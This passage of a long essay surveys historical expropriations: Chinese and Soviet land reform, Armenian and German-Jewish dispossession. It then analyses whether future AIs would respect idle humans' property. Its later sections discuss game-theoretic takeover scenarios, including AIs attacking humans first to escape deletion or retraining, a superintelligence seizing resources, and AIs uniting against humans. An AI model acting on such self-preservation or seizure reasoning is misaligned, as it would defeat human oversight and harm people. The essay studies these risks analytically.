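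This helps explain why China held public meetings even though soldiers could have emptied the landlords' houses more quickly. It explains less about the Soviet Union, where the police ran the deportations and collective farms received most of the property. Soviet villagers who took part mainly named kulaks and helped confiscate their property, and many villagers rioted against the campaign instead.

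It is hard to tell how much the killing added to the loyalty that peasants would have felt just for receiving land. Buyers of church land in France and new landowners in Taiwan supported the governments that protected their titles, though they had not attacked anyone. In parts of southern China, activists struggled to persuade poor peasants to accuse landlords from their own clan. This suggests the party needed the meetings partly to create the hatred it claimed peasants already felt.

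### The cost of losing good farmers

Both governments punished people for doing things that make farming productive. A peasant who bought a second horse, hired help at harvest or saved enough to lend money was more likely to be classed as a kulak. Many deported farmers then worked felling trees, so the Soviet Union lost most of the value of their knowledge of their land.

The farmers who remained learned that it was dangerous to prosper. In five villages in Shanxi, China, about a third of the households that had become poorer after land reform hesitated to put much effort into their farms. Chinese agriculture still recovered well by 1952, because the civil war had ended and more fertilizer was available. Most landlords had also survived and kept a small plot, so China lost fewer of its experienced farmers than the Soviet Union did. In both countries, collectivization seems to have done more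 damage than the transfer of property from rich to poor.

### What confiscation could not take

The old Chinese elite lost almost all its physical property, but its families did not stay poor. Alesina and colleagues used a 2010 survey in which rural people reported the class label their family had received. They compared the people from landlord or rich peasant families, about 5% of the total, with others of the same age in the same county.

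| Generation | Year of birth | Elite families compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparents | Before 1940 | About 10 percentage points more likely to have finished secondary school |
| Parents | 1940–65 | Earned 18% less in 2010, with no advantage in schooling |
| Grandchildren | 1966–90 | Earned 16% more in 2010, with 0.75 more years of schooling |

An earlier version, *Persistence through Revolutions*, put the grandchildren's income advantage at 17%. The advantage is about the same for descendants of landlords alone, who were more likely to have lived on rent.

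Alesina and colleagues think elite families recovered by passing on human capital at home. The parents read better than their neighbours, by as much as two extra years of school would normally achieve, although the government had kept many of them out of school. Elite families also tended to marry one another and may have helped one another through clan networks. Hidden wealth probably doesn't explain the recovery, because the parents' generation was more likely than other people to go hungry in the famine of 1959–61, and rural families never got their land back.

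The grandchildren worked about 235 more hours a year than other people. If a normal working year is 2,000 hours, that is 12% more work, so longer hours may account for most of the 16% gap in income. They were also more likely to believe that hard work brings success. Allowing for these values and attitudes reduces the income gap by three quarters, though successful people may be more likely to credit hard work. But in the study, teenagers from elite families who had not started working had similar attitudes.

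The survey leaves out families that left no descendants and many people who moved to the cities. Alesina and colleagues argue that too few of the elite died for the missing families to explain the result, and that leaving out migrants probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

These skills did little for the parents while the government barred them from good schools and jobs. The advantage appeared after 1978, when China allowed private business again and universities were admitting students on merit. It is largest among the youngest grandchildren, who have spent their whole careers in a market economy.

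## When did dispossession lead to extermination?

The Soviet and Chinese governments killed many kulaks and landlords, but most survived. The Ottoman government tried to destroy the whole Armenian minority during the First World War, and Nazi Germany tried to do the same to the Jews during the Second. Both took nearly everything their victims owned. Historians disagree about how much the desire for this property motivated the killing.

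### The Armenians' "abandoned" property

Most Ottoman Armenians were peasants, but Armenians made up a large share of the empire's merchants and craftsmen. Between 1894 and 1896, mobs and irregular cavalry killed perhaps 100,000 Armenians or more, and Kurdish chiefs and local notables took many Armenian fields. In 1909, mobs killed about 20,000 more around the city of Adana. Most of the community survived these attacks and kept its homes and shops.

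In 1913 the Committee of Union and Progress (CUP), the party of the Young Turks, seized full power in a coup. It wanted a "national economy" run by Muslim Turks. *Confiscation and Colonization* (Ungor 2011) describes how the party turned to boycotts, dismissals and attacks on Armenian businesses across the empire after the Ottomans entered the First World War in 1914.

In the spring of 1915 the Ottoman government began deporting Armenians towards the Syrian desert. It passed a deportation law on 27 May, after the deportations had started, and on 10 June it set up Abandoned Properties Commissions, 33 in all, to list, sell and hand out what the deportees had left. A notice in the city of Kayseri that month gave Armenians ten days to comply. It ordered them to close their shops with the goods inside, banned them from selling anything, and promised that they would get everything back when they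 returned.

The government's orders to officials contradict that promise. The Interior Ministry forbade Armenians to rent out their houses, sell to foreigners, send property to relatives abroad, leave valuables with American missionaries or mail them to the places they were being deported to. A government only looking after the property would have had little reason to object to most of this. In August the ministry told officials in Balıkesir that the deportees should no longer have any connection to their possessions.

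A law of September 1915 required the commissions to pay the deportees' debts and hold the rest of the money in their names. Legally, the state still owed this money to people it was killing. Akçam and Kurt argue in *The Spirit of the Laws* that a government can carry out a genocide without abolishing its legal system. They add that the wartime decrees still support property rights in Turkey, which has refused to return Armenian property although it agreed to do so in treaties.

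Officials sold much of the property cheaply to local Turks. In January 1916 the interior minister, Talaat, ordered them to use Armenian goods to set up Muslim-only companies, with shares costing as little as half a lira. One buyer in Kayseri paid 200 lira for an Armenian workshop and resold it two days later for 2,000, which angered the ministry because it wanted Muslims to run such businesses. Talaat's notebook records that settlers received 20,545 buildings and 267,536 acres of land. Party leaders took many of the best houses. Ungor and Polatel (2011), in *Confiscation and Destruction*, describe institutions and individuals competing to keep the property.

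Most estimates of the Armenian dead lie between 600,000 and 1.5 million. Soldiers and irregulars massacred many, and others died of hunger and disease during the deportations.

### What a German Jew could take abroad

The Nazis took eight years to do to Germany's Jews what the CUP did to many Armenians within weeks. They organized a boycott of Jewish shops in April 1933 and dismissed Jewish civil servants. Jewish owners sold their businesses under pressure, often for much less than the firms were worth. The Nazis called the removal of Jews from jobs and businesses "Aryanization".

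Before 1938 the state mainly robbed Jews who emigrated. They had to pay 25% of their wealth as a "flight tax", which an earlier government had introduced in 1931 to stop rich people from moving money abroad. The Nazis lowered the threshold so that middle-class families had to pay it too. The rest of an emigrant's money went into a blocked account, and the central bank exchanged only part of it for foreign currency.

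Ritschl (2019), in *Fiscal Destruction*, estimates that part for each year. The table applies the estimates to a family with 100,000 Reichsmarks.

| Year | Flight tax | Share of the rest exchanged | Value the family could take abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 25,000 | 50% | 37,500 |
| 1934 | 25,000 | 80% | 60,000 |
| 1935 | 25,000 | 35% | 26,250 |
| 1936 | 25,000 | 19% | 14,250 |
| 1937 | 25,000 | 10% | 7,500 |

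Many families lost even more. The estimates assume that the bank treated Jews like everyone else, which Ritschl thinks is clearly untrue. Tax officials also valued property at its normal market price, whatever the owner had received. If a family had to sell a house worth 100,000 for 60,000 in 1937, it still paid 25,000 in tax. That left 35,000, of which it could take 3,500 abroad.

A family that stayed in 1937 faced worsening persecution but still had most of its savings, so the tax on emigrating gave it a reason to wait. In 1938 staying became ruinous too. In April the government ordered Jews to declare any assets above 5,000 Reichsmarks. After the pogrom of 9–10 November, often called Kristallnacht, it imposed a 20% levy on the declared assets, which it later raised to 25%. A decree of 12 November barred Jews from running shops and made companies dismiss their last Jewish board members.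 Another in December let officials force the sale of Jewish businesses. Many more Jews now tried to leave, but the government cut the foreign currency they could get to almost nothing.

Trains began taking Jews from Germany to ghettos and killing sites in the east in October 1941. On 25 November a decree took the citizenship and property of all Jews living abroad, including those the police would later deport. Some elderly people had signed contracts to pay for a place in what they thought was a retirement home at Theresienstadt, which was a ghetto. Deportees also had to hand over a quarter of their remaining cash, supposedly for food on the journey. Former finance officials reported in 1947 that this money had helped pay for the deportations.

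### What it cost German companies

Aryanization also hurt companies that were not considered Jewish. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) covers all 655 German firms listed on the Berlin stock exchange in 1932. It defines Jews by ancestry, as the Nazis did, and finds that they held about 16% of the senior positions in these firms. A third of these Jewish managers were gone by the end of 1933, and almost all by 1938.

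Huber and his co-authors compared the share prices of firms that had employed more and fewer Jewish managers. Before 1933 these prices had moved together. Afterwards, the average firm that had employed Jewish managers lost 22% of its management and was worth about 10% less than a firm that had employed none. The gap was still about 11% in July 1943. The affected firms' dividends and profits also fell by comparison.

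General hostility to these firms doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was just as large among firms the government favoured. Prices fell only where the firm lost a large share of its university-educated managers or its connections to other companies. By contrast, the prices of firms that people regarded as Jewish fell after 1935 but had recovered by 1943, by which time non-Jews had taken over all of them. Replacing the owners may therefore have done less lasting harm than losing the managers.

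In total, the dismissals lowered the value of listed firms by about 1.8% of a year's national product. Based on national product in 1936, the loss was about 1.4 billion Reichsmarks, more than half of the 2.65 billion that the state collected from Jews in Germany from 1938 on. The calculation assumes that the dismissals didn't affect firms without Jewish managers.

The cost of dismissing Jews deterred hardly any companies. No law forced most private companies to dismiss them before November 1938, yet many did so in 1933. Shareholders bore the loss, while the people who pushed out their Jewish colleagues took the vacated jobs. Shareholders may not have noticed the loss, because the stock market was rising after 1933 and the affected firms' shares rose too, only by less.

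### Did plunder buy the Germans' support?

The historian Götz Aly argued in *Hitler's Beneficiaries* (2005) that most Germans supported the Nazis because they gained materially. He claimed that ordinary Germans paid only 10% of the cost of the war and richer Germans 20%, while the other 70% came from robbing Jews and occupied Europe.

Aly gives many examples of such gains. At one point German soldiers in France were posting more than three million parcels home a month. The future novelist Heinrich Böll promised his family half a suckling pig, and later sent butter from the Crimea. *It Never Occurred to Them*, in the London Review of Books, credits Aly with the first systematic study of what happened to Jewish possessions in occupied Europe, including how finance officials moved the stolen wealth into the German budget.

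Aly's 70% figure is wrong, though. The historian Tooze, in *Solicitous dictatorship*, puts the foreign share at 25 to 28%. He explains that Aly did not count money the government borrowed from Germans as a burden on them, because the Nazis hoped to make defeated countries repay it. But the loans were a burden on Germans during the war, since a tank built in 1942 uses the steel and labour of 1942, however the government pays for it. If Germans paid 30% of the cost in taxes and foreigners paid 28%, German savers must have lent the other 42%. Adding their loans to the foreign share gives Aly's 70%. *Was Nazi Germany an Accommodating Dictatorship?*, a study of wartime taxes on the rich, also concludes that Aly clearly overestimates plunder.

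The wealth of Germany's own Jews could have paid for very little of the war. They were less than 1% of the population, and rearmament was taking almost 20% of national income by 1939. At that rate, the whole 2.65 billion would have covered about two months of rearmament.

In a summary for VoxEU, Ritschl reports that some Nazi officials believed Jews owned up to 20% of Germany's wealth, and that such beliefs seem to have encouraged the government to plan their expropriation in 1936. He estimates that Jews actually owned between 0.9% and 1.6% of private capital such as land, buildings and machines. A few very rich families may have made the exaggeration easier to believe, since people of Jewish origin were 22% of the 747 richest Prussians in 1908.

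The desire to take Jews' wealth explains the 1938 levy on German Jews much better than it explains the murders. By 1941 the state had already taken much of what German Jews had owned, and it could have confiscated the rest without killing them. Most of the nearly six million Jews whom the Nazis and their allies murdered lived in Poland and the Soviet Union, and many were poor. The Nazis also murdered at least 200,000 Roma, most of whom owned little.

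Some historians point to other material motives. Christian Gerlach argues that German officials hurried the murder of Jews in the east because food was short and they wanted fewer "useless mouths" to feed. Aly thinks Hitler deported Berlin's remaining Jews partly to free their homes for Germans whose houses had been bombed. Both may be right about the timing. But food and housing shortages can't explain why officials targeted Jews in particular.

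A review of Aly's book in The Nation objects that he leaves out ideology, and that devoted supporters wouldn't have needed such expensive bribes. It also notes that Germans became much poorer after 1945 without trying to revive Nazism. This point is weaker, because foreign armies then occupied the country. Bajohr (2007), in *Robbery, Ideology, and Realpolitik*, criticizes both Aly and many of his opponents for separating ideology from practical motives, since antisemitism also motivated the robbery. That seems right. A German could take a cheap flat in 1941 without hating Jews, but the government offered him a Jewish family's flat because of what its leaders believed about Jews.

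The same division of motives fits the Armenian case fairly well. Ungor thinks that the CUP's leaders acted from ideological conviction, that many local people joined in for the loot, and that the party won their loyalty by letting them keep it.

### What the wars changed

Neither government began to exterminate these minorities until it was fighting a major war. Russia badly defeated the Ottoman army early in 1915, and CUP leaders feared that Armenians would help the Russians. German units began killing Soviet Jews en masse after invading the Soviet Union in June 1941, and the regime extended the killing to the rest of Europe over the following months.

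War also removed a restraint. In 1936 the German government considered a special levy on Jews but shelved it, possibly for fear of foreign retaliation. Once Germany was fighting Britain, the Soviet Union and eventually the United States, those countries could threaten little that they weren't already doing. Britain, France and Russia warned in May 1915 that they would hold Ottoman leaders responsible for the massacres, but they too were already at war with the empire.

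It is hard to argue that dispossession caused the Armenian genocide, because in 1915 the state deported Armenians first and seized their property immediately afterwards, as parts of one campaign. In Germany the robbery came years before the killing, but for most of that time the government wanted Jews to emigrate. There is a stronger case that dispossession made killing easier once leaders wanted it.

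### How robbery made killing easier

Losing their money made it harder for people to escape. About 304,000 of Germany's 522,000 Jews emigrated before the war, according to Huber and colleagues. But countries that might have admitted the others often didn't want penniless refugees, and many wouldn't let refugees work. An engineer who had lost his savings to German taxes still had his training, but he couldn't live on it where he wasn't allowed to work. Buggle, Mayer and colleagues (2023), in *The Refugee's Dilemma*, estimate that if other countries had lifted these work restrictions after 1935, Jewish emigration would have been 12 to 20% higher and deaths 6 to 10% lower. Armenians couldn't choose whether to leave, but Ungor argues that losing their property also took away their chances of finding refuge or resisting.

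Robbery also gives its beneficiaries something to lose if the owners come back. Ungor quotes a historian who found that the CUP's local members and the shareholders of the new Muslim companies were usually the same people. After the Ottoman defeat, a new government in Istanbul cancelled the property law, and some survivors recovered their homes, but the nationalists in Ankara restored the law in 1922.

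This fear better explains why survivors couldn't return than why the killing began. Most Armenians were dead or in the desert before anyone had held their property for long. In Germany, people who had bought Jewish firms cheaply in the 1930s had little to fear from the former owners while the Nazis were in power. New owners can also seek protection without killing the old ones. The French buyers of church land feared for decades that they would lose it, but they wanted secure titles, which didn't require killing the clergy.

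The laws that took people's property also took away their legal standing. The German decree of November 1941 stripped deportees of their citizenship, leaving them no state of their own that might protect them. Dragu and Polborn argue that clear laws can help officials refuse together to violate people's rights, but here the law ordered the violation, so a clerk could help to ruin a family by doing his job. The paperwork was also useful to the governments carrying out the deportations. In November 1915 the Ottoman government asked for lists of Armenian merchants it had not yet deported, with details of their property and their relatives abroad.

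From 1941 the government of Bulgaria, an ally of Germany, imposed a heavy special tax on Jewish property and drove Jews out of many businesses. In March 1943 it handed over more than 11,000 Jews from the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia it had occupied, and the Germans murdered almost all of them. It was also preparing to deport Jews from Bulgaria itself, but members of parliament and church leaders protested, and nearly all of the roughly 48,000 Jews there survived. They too had lost much of their property, but they were Bulgarian citizens with neighbours and politicians who would speak for them. The government had refused citizenship to most Jews in the occupied territories.

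Most expropriations have not ended in extermination. The governments of Uganda, Estonia and Taiwan, for example, never tried to exterminate the owners they dispossessed. Assadi attributes exterminations to irrational ideologies, and the German case largely supports him.

The CUP didn't always follow robbery with extermination. In 1914 it used armed bands to drive more than 100,000 Greeks from the Aegean coast and gave much of their property to Muslim refugees. Most escaped to Greece, which was willing to take them and had a navy the Ottoman government feared. The Armenians of 1915 had no state of their own to flee to. Many other Ottoman Greeks died in deportations later in the war.

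## Why might AIs respect the property of humans who do no work?

Uganda eventually invited its Asian traders back. Humans who lived on rent and dividends while AIs did all the work would be more like Taiwan's landlords, whom Taiwan never needed again. Some writers still think AIs would have selfish reasons to respect these humans' property. Most of these reasons involve trade with humans, but the one Guive Assadi gives depends only on what AIs need from one another.

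### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) treat humans and AIs as two players in a game. The AIs are very roughly as capable as people and want things that people don't. Under current law, a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it at will. The company often has good reason to, because an AI that shares 80% of its goals is worth more to it than one that shares 40%. A deleted AI can't pursue its own goals, so the AI has good reason to attack first.

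Each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or it can leave the other alone.

| | AIs get | Humans get |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Only the AIs attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only the humans attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Both sides attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with a third of what peace would have given them. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, since they already expect humans to destroy them.

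A law against deleting AIs might help a little. Suppose it makes companies treat AIs well enough that obedient AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans get more from exploiting the AIs than the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone. But this depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack brought only 3,999, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law, because everything it gave to AIs would come from humans.

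Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Courts could then enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. They couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. But each small bargain leaves both sides better off, and an attack would prevent future ones.

Suppose that trade brings each side 200 a year and that both have a discount factor of 0.95. Future trade is then worth 4,000 to each, which raises the value of peace to 7,000, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. If trade brings only 50 a year, peace is worth 4,000, less than the attack. Even 200 a year doesn't guarantee peace in this example, because a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting. Each side also has to believe that the other will hold back.

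The argument therefore works only if humans have something valuable to sell. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could give humans work to sell long after AIs surpass them at everything. An AI that can earn 1,000 an hour designing medicines would lose money by spending that hour checking deliveries, so it would rather pay a person 10 to do it. But a company can also copy the AI. If running another copy costs 1 an hour, nobody will pay a person 10 for the same work. Comparative advantage may ensure that people can sell their labour at some price, but not that the price will be enough to live on or that AIs would lose much without their work.

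Humans could also rent out land and computers without working. But AIs could seize both, so this kind of trade gives them less reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein exclude from their argument AIs so powerful that they need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking.

### The superintelligence that wants zinc

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers AIs far more powerful than people. In his example, a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson describes four situations.

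At first, human governments can still punish the AI for stealing. It buys the zinc if punishing a theft would hurt humans less than tolerating it. If punishment would hurt them more, the threat isn't credible, so the AI steals the zinc.

Thompson then assumes that nobody can punish the AI but that humans can move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. Suppose the local AI gets 10 this year if it takes all the zinc, but only 2 in each later year because humans have moved production away. If it takes only part of the zinc, production stays and the AI gets 6 every year. Taking part is better for any AI with a discount factor above 0.5.

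If humans cannot leave, the AI behaves like Olson's stationary bandit and taxes them instead of taking everything, so that they keep producing. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

In the last situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it doesn't care about later production. Humans respond by producing only what they need to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, but it can pay in advance for more to be mined. If buying zinc is worth 8 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 6, it will pay in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least 0.75. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

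He concludes that humans face full predation only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But all the humans in his analysis are producers. The table shows what happens if AIs run the mines and humans only own them.

| What restrains the AI | If humans only own the mines |
|---|---|
| Governments punish theft | Still works, if somebody is willing and able to enforce the law for humans |
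| Humans can move to a rival AI | Protects only wealth that they can move in time, and the mines stay behind |
| Humans will produce less after a theft | Fails, because they produce nothing anyway |
| Humans won't produce more until the AI pays | Fails for the same reason |

An AI that seizes a mine run by other AIs might get 10 every year, instead of 10 once and 2 a year afterwards. However patient it was, it would then gain more by stealing than by accepting 6 a year. Patience protected the humans in Thompson's model only because robbing them reduced output.

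Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that humans could pay it to limit pollution or other harm. But an AI could have no use for human labour and still want the land, metals and energy that humans own. If it were able to take these by force, it would also have little reason to accept payment instead.

Punishment is the only one of the four protections that could work fully for humans who produce nothing. In Hanson's scenario, these humans couldn't punish a thief themselves, because AIs would staff the police and the courts. Those AIs would need a reason to protect people who can give them nothing in return.

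### Assadi's answer

Assadi thinks AIs would protect human owners because they would need secure property in their dealings with one another. He illustrates this with Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of sympathy, but mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People would work and invest less, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

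This argument doesn't require AIs to like humans or share their values. Assadi doubts that respect for property is a human instinct, pointing out that hunter-gatherers generally made good hunters share their kills. An AI that cared only about paperclips could work, save and spend its savings on paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world, but a revolution could fail or leave its own savings unprotected.

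Assadi wants AIs to have property rights because an AI that owns nothing has no savings to protect. He adds that companies would then have to build AIs that willingly paid back the cost of training them, so companies would profit from making AIs that share the companies' goals. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, objected that a company able to make such AIs could make them respect humans without giving the AIs property rights. Assadi replied that later generations of AIs might drift from the values of the first ones, and that humans would need the protection of property rights then.

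Alaskans are much harder to single out than idle humans would be, because they work and vote, and any other American could move to Alaska. Assadi's discussion of the Cherokees suggests that being hard to single out matters. In the 1830s the United States took the Cherokees' land in Georgia, although it had made treaties with them and many had taken up modern farming. Assadi considers this irrational, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises, which made later wars more costly. But it didn't frighten white farmers, who went on planting because they didn't expect the government to treat them like Cherokees.

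### Drawing the line at usefulness

Filan suggested in the AXRP interview that AIs could take the property of owners who produce nothing and spare everyone else. A less capable AI that still did useful work would then keep its property.

Assadi replied with an example of three tiers of AI, called A, B and C from weakest to strongest. The A AIs are useful now, but better models will eventually replace them, and the A AIs will then live on their savings, as the humans do. If AIs have already set a precedent of taking everything from those who do no work, the A AIs will lose everything too. So they should defend the humans now, much as one group in Weingast's game helps another because the ruler may rob the helpers next.

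Suppose an AI has savings of 100 and expects to become obsolete in ten years. If AIs divide up the humans' wealth, it will receive 20, but its chance of losing its savings once it is obsolete will rise from 5% to 50%. This increases its expected loss by 45, ten years from now. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, that increase is equivalent to losing about 27 today, so the AI should oppose taking the humans' wealth. At 0.90, it is equivalent to losing only about 16, so the AI should join in.

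How much there is to take also matters. If humans still owned most of the world's wealth, the AI's share might be 200 instead of 20, and it would come out ahead even if it lost its savings of 100. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more and invest it. On this reasoning, humans would be in most danger if AIs took over the work while humans still owned nearly everything, and safest after humans had become a fairly small part of the economy.

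Some AIs might never become obsolete, either because they can keep upgrading themselves or because progress eventually stops. Filan imagined that such AIs did 60% of the work and weaker ones the other 40%. Assadi thought the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay if they saw humans being robbed. Filan answered that the best AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, whereas the conquerors of Alaska couldn't turn the land into more conquerors. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that small models might remain the cheapest way to do simple jobs. Neither could say how easy it would be to wreck a well-guarded computer. The threat of a strike would protect humans only if the weaker AIs were willing to strike over someone else's property and the best AIs needed their work.

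### What War Communism can show

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921 of nationalizing industry, requisitioning grain and banning private trade. By the figures he gave in the AXRP interview, industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people.

Russia was also fighting a civil war for most of that time. The Bolsheviks lost control of Ukraine's coal and Baku's oil for long periods, so factories ran out of fuel. Foreign powers blockaded the country, and the army took men, horses and trains. Industrial output was already falling in 1917, before the Bolsheviks seized power. So we can't tell from these figures how much of the collapse came from taking property.

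The government gave up requisitioning and the ban on trade in 1921 but kept the large factories. By the late 1920s, industry had roughly regained its pre-war output. Peace probably explains much of this recovery, but it happened without the former owners, so the requisitions and the ban on trade seem to have done more lasting damage than the loss of the factory owners.

War Communism also took property from people who were working. A peasant who lost his surplus grain had an obvious reason to sow less the next year. Assadi's argument depends on a different claim, that robbing the idle frightens people who work. The record on rentiers gives that claim little support, since taking their land did no clear lasting harm to farming in Taiwan or France. War Communism is good evidence that an economy needs some security for the people who do the work, but it doesn't show that this security has to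 extend to anyone else.

### Property law for AIs only

If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that AIs probably wouldn't extend respect for property to humans. Two AIs could promise to respect each other's belongings without agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and AIs might see taking things from humans the same way.

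AIs might also be able to trust one another in ways that humans couldn't, such as by inspecting each other's minds for dishonest intentions or jointly building a third AI to enforce their agreements. Humans would lack the skill to tell a trustworthy design from a trick. The website compares human ownership of the future to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. Nobody could predict exactly how the city's people would take over, but the arrangement wouldn't last.

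Assadi doubts that AIs will trust one another so easily, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them, and one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built AI. He also thinks the main reason people don't trade with ants is that ants can't understand an offer, whereas humans can. A man selling ice cream on a beach couldn't follow Amazon's contracts or software, yet Amazon doesn't rob him. But he is also protected by the police, who are stronger than Amazon and don't work for it.

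In the AXRP interview, Filan raised the harder example of people who keep eating pigs, although this might teach future AIs that the strong may do as they like with the weak. Assadi replied that pigs don't follow any rule against killing pigs, and that most people have never considered how AIs might judge them. AIs, by contrast, would know from the start that more capable AIs were coming.

AIs would be much safer under a rule that protected only AIs than under one that protected only useful owners, because an AI will probably become obsolete one day but will never become human. It could insist that the law protect every AI, working or retired, and still take its share of what the humans owned. People have made similar rules. For decades, South Africa's courts protected white owners while its governments drove black families off their land.

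Assadi considers this possibility and asks why AIs would unite against humans instead of forming mixed alliances. He notes that most natural dividing lines never lead to war. He thinks AIs would be most likely to unite if humans denied them rights, and points to slave revolts in which the rebels killed free people indiscriminately. His point about dividing lines is a reason to expect that AIs might never unite against humans, but it doesn't show that they would have to fear one another if they did.

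### Assadi's conditions

Assadi's argument depends above all on AIs becoming powerful gradually. If a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, quickly outgrew the rest of the economy, it wouldn't need anyone else's trust. This could happen if AIs improved their own software and each improvement sped up the next. Such a feedback loop keeps accelerating if software efficiency doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles. Assadi gives this only a 5 to 10% chance, because AIs would have to make these improvements without many new chips or much outside data. He instead expects AIs to spend a long time better than people at some tasks and worse at others, working alongside them under the same property law.

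There must also be many kinds of AI at different levels, so that most of them can expect to fall behind. And they mustn't be especially hostile to humans, since an AI that hated humans might rob them even at a loss to itself.

Assadi cites the British colonization of Tasmania in the nineteenth century as an example of what can happen when two groups meet suddenly. The settlers were far more powerful than the Aboriginal Tasmanians, shared no legal system with them and took all their land. He thinks this may be the clearest case in which taking everything was rational for the people who did it.

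In the AXRP interview, Assadi put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% if AIs get property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't. These figures don't cover ordinary expropriation, in which people could lose everything they own without being killed or enslaved. He expects wars and revolutions to continue among societies with various mixtures of humans and AIs, and some people to lose their property in them.

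## Which historical protections would human owners keep?

Human owners who did no work would no longer be protected by being useful, but they might still have mobility, law, bargaining power, outside protectors or a shared stake. How well each would protect them depends partly on whether an AI or a government of other humans is trying to take their wealth.

### Seizure without the loss of skill

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the majority gains from a seizure if the owners' share of national income is larger than the share the seizure would destroy. Suppose a seizure destroys 10% of income through fighting and damage, 5% by frightening other owners, and 30% because nobody else can do the owners' work. The majority then gains only if the owners receive more than 45% of income. If the owners do no work, the 30% loss disappears and the threshold falls to 15%.

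The owners' share would probably rise as well. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put capital's historical share of income in developed countries at 20 to 40%, and expect it to approach 100% once machines can replace all labour. The table sets total income before the seizure at 100.

| Owners | Owners' income | Income destroyed | Everyone else's income before | Everyone else's income after |
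|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants with skills nobody else has | 40 | 45 | 60 | 55 |
| Idle owners | 40 | 15 | 60 | 85 |
| Idle humans who own nearly everything | 90 | 15 | 10 | 85 |
| Idle humans who own little | 10 | 15 | 90 | 85 |

In the last two rows, "everyone else" means the AIs, and their income is whatever they can spend on their own goals. They gain a great deal by robbing humans who own nearly everything, but lose slightly by robbing humans who own a tenth. The loss in the last row depends on the assumption that robbing a small group does as much damage as robbing a large one, which is doubtful. If the damage were only 5%, the AIs would gain there too.

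### Seizing a company without stopping it

Other humans could also take the owners' wealth. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Fernando Borretti imagines an economy in which AIs do all the work, a human government enforces the law, and a small class of shareholders sits between them. Unlike the old aristocracy, which supplied army officers, these shareholders supply nothing, and their wealth consists of claims on profits that the government has to enforce.

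In Borretti's scenario, a war comes and the government wants the owners' factories. When the owners sue, the government arrests them and changes the names in the share register. The AI that runs an arms company keeps building missiles under a new board of generals and politicians. Borretti accepts that countries that respect property have done better than countries that don't, but he thinks this is because people work less when they expect to be robbed. An aligned AI, meaning one that does what its developers intended, would work as hard as before.

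Taiwan's tenants also kept farming after their landlords lost the land, so Borretti may be right that production would continue. But the government could still lose by taking the owners' wealth. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that heavily taxed robots might work just as hard but towards different ends, because someone else would choose what they make. Ministers might choose badly, as the managers of many Malaysian state enterprises did. People might also save less, though a government that controlled the companies could do the saving itself.

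Borretti assumes, too, that the AIs obey whoever holds the shares. An AI loyal to the old owners might hide assets or refuse to work. He expects governments to keep autonomous weapons away from companies, so such an AI would have little to fight with. If he is right, making AIs obedient would protect owners from the AIs but leave them exposed to whoever controls the state. He doesn't expect those people to keep control either, because human officials would be the slowest part of any government and countries at war would hand more and more decisions to AIs.

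### Moving abroad, and help from abroad

Owners can currently move capital between countries much more easily than workers can move themselves, so Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect that many taxes on capital would need international agreement. Mobility could therefore protect shareholders from one greedy government. They also argue that nearly all income would eventually go to physical capital such as computers and robots, and mobility would then protect shareholders less. A data centre full of chips is hard to move once built beside a power plant. Idle owners who fled to a rival AI, as Thompson suggests humans might, would have to leave the data centre behind.

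When countries seized the property of foreign oil companies, the companies' home governments could boycott or invade those countries. An American who owned shares in a Chinese AI company might get similar help as long as humans ran the American government. If AIs ran every major government, human owners would have no outside help unless some AIs had their own reasons to stop others from robbing humans.

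### Who would enforce the law?

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that each AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers it needs to exist. An AI that tried to take over the world would then threaten the property of all the others, so humans and the remaining AIs would have good reason to stop it together. AIs would gain these rights gradually, as each side showed that the other could trust it.

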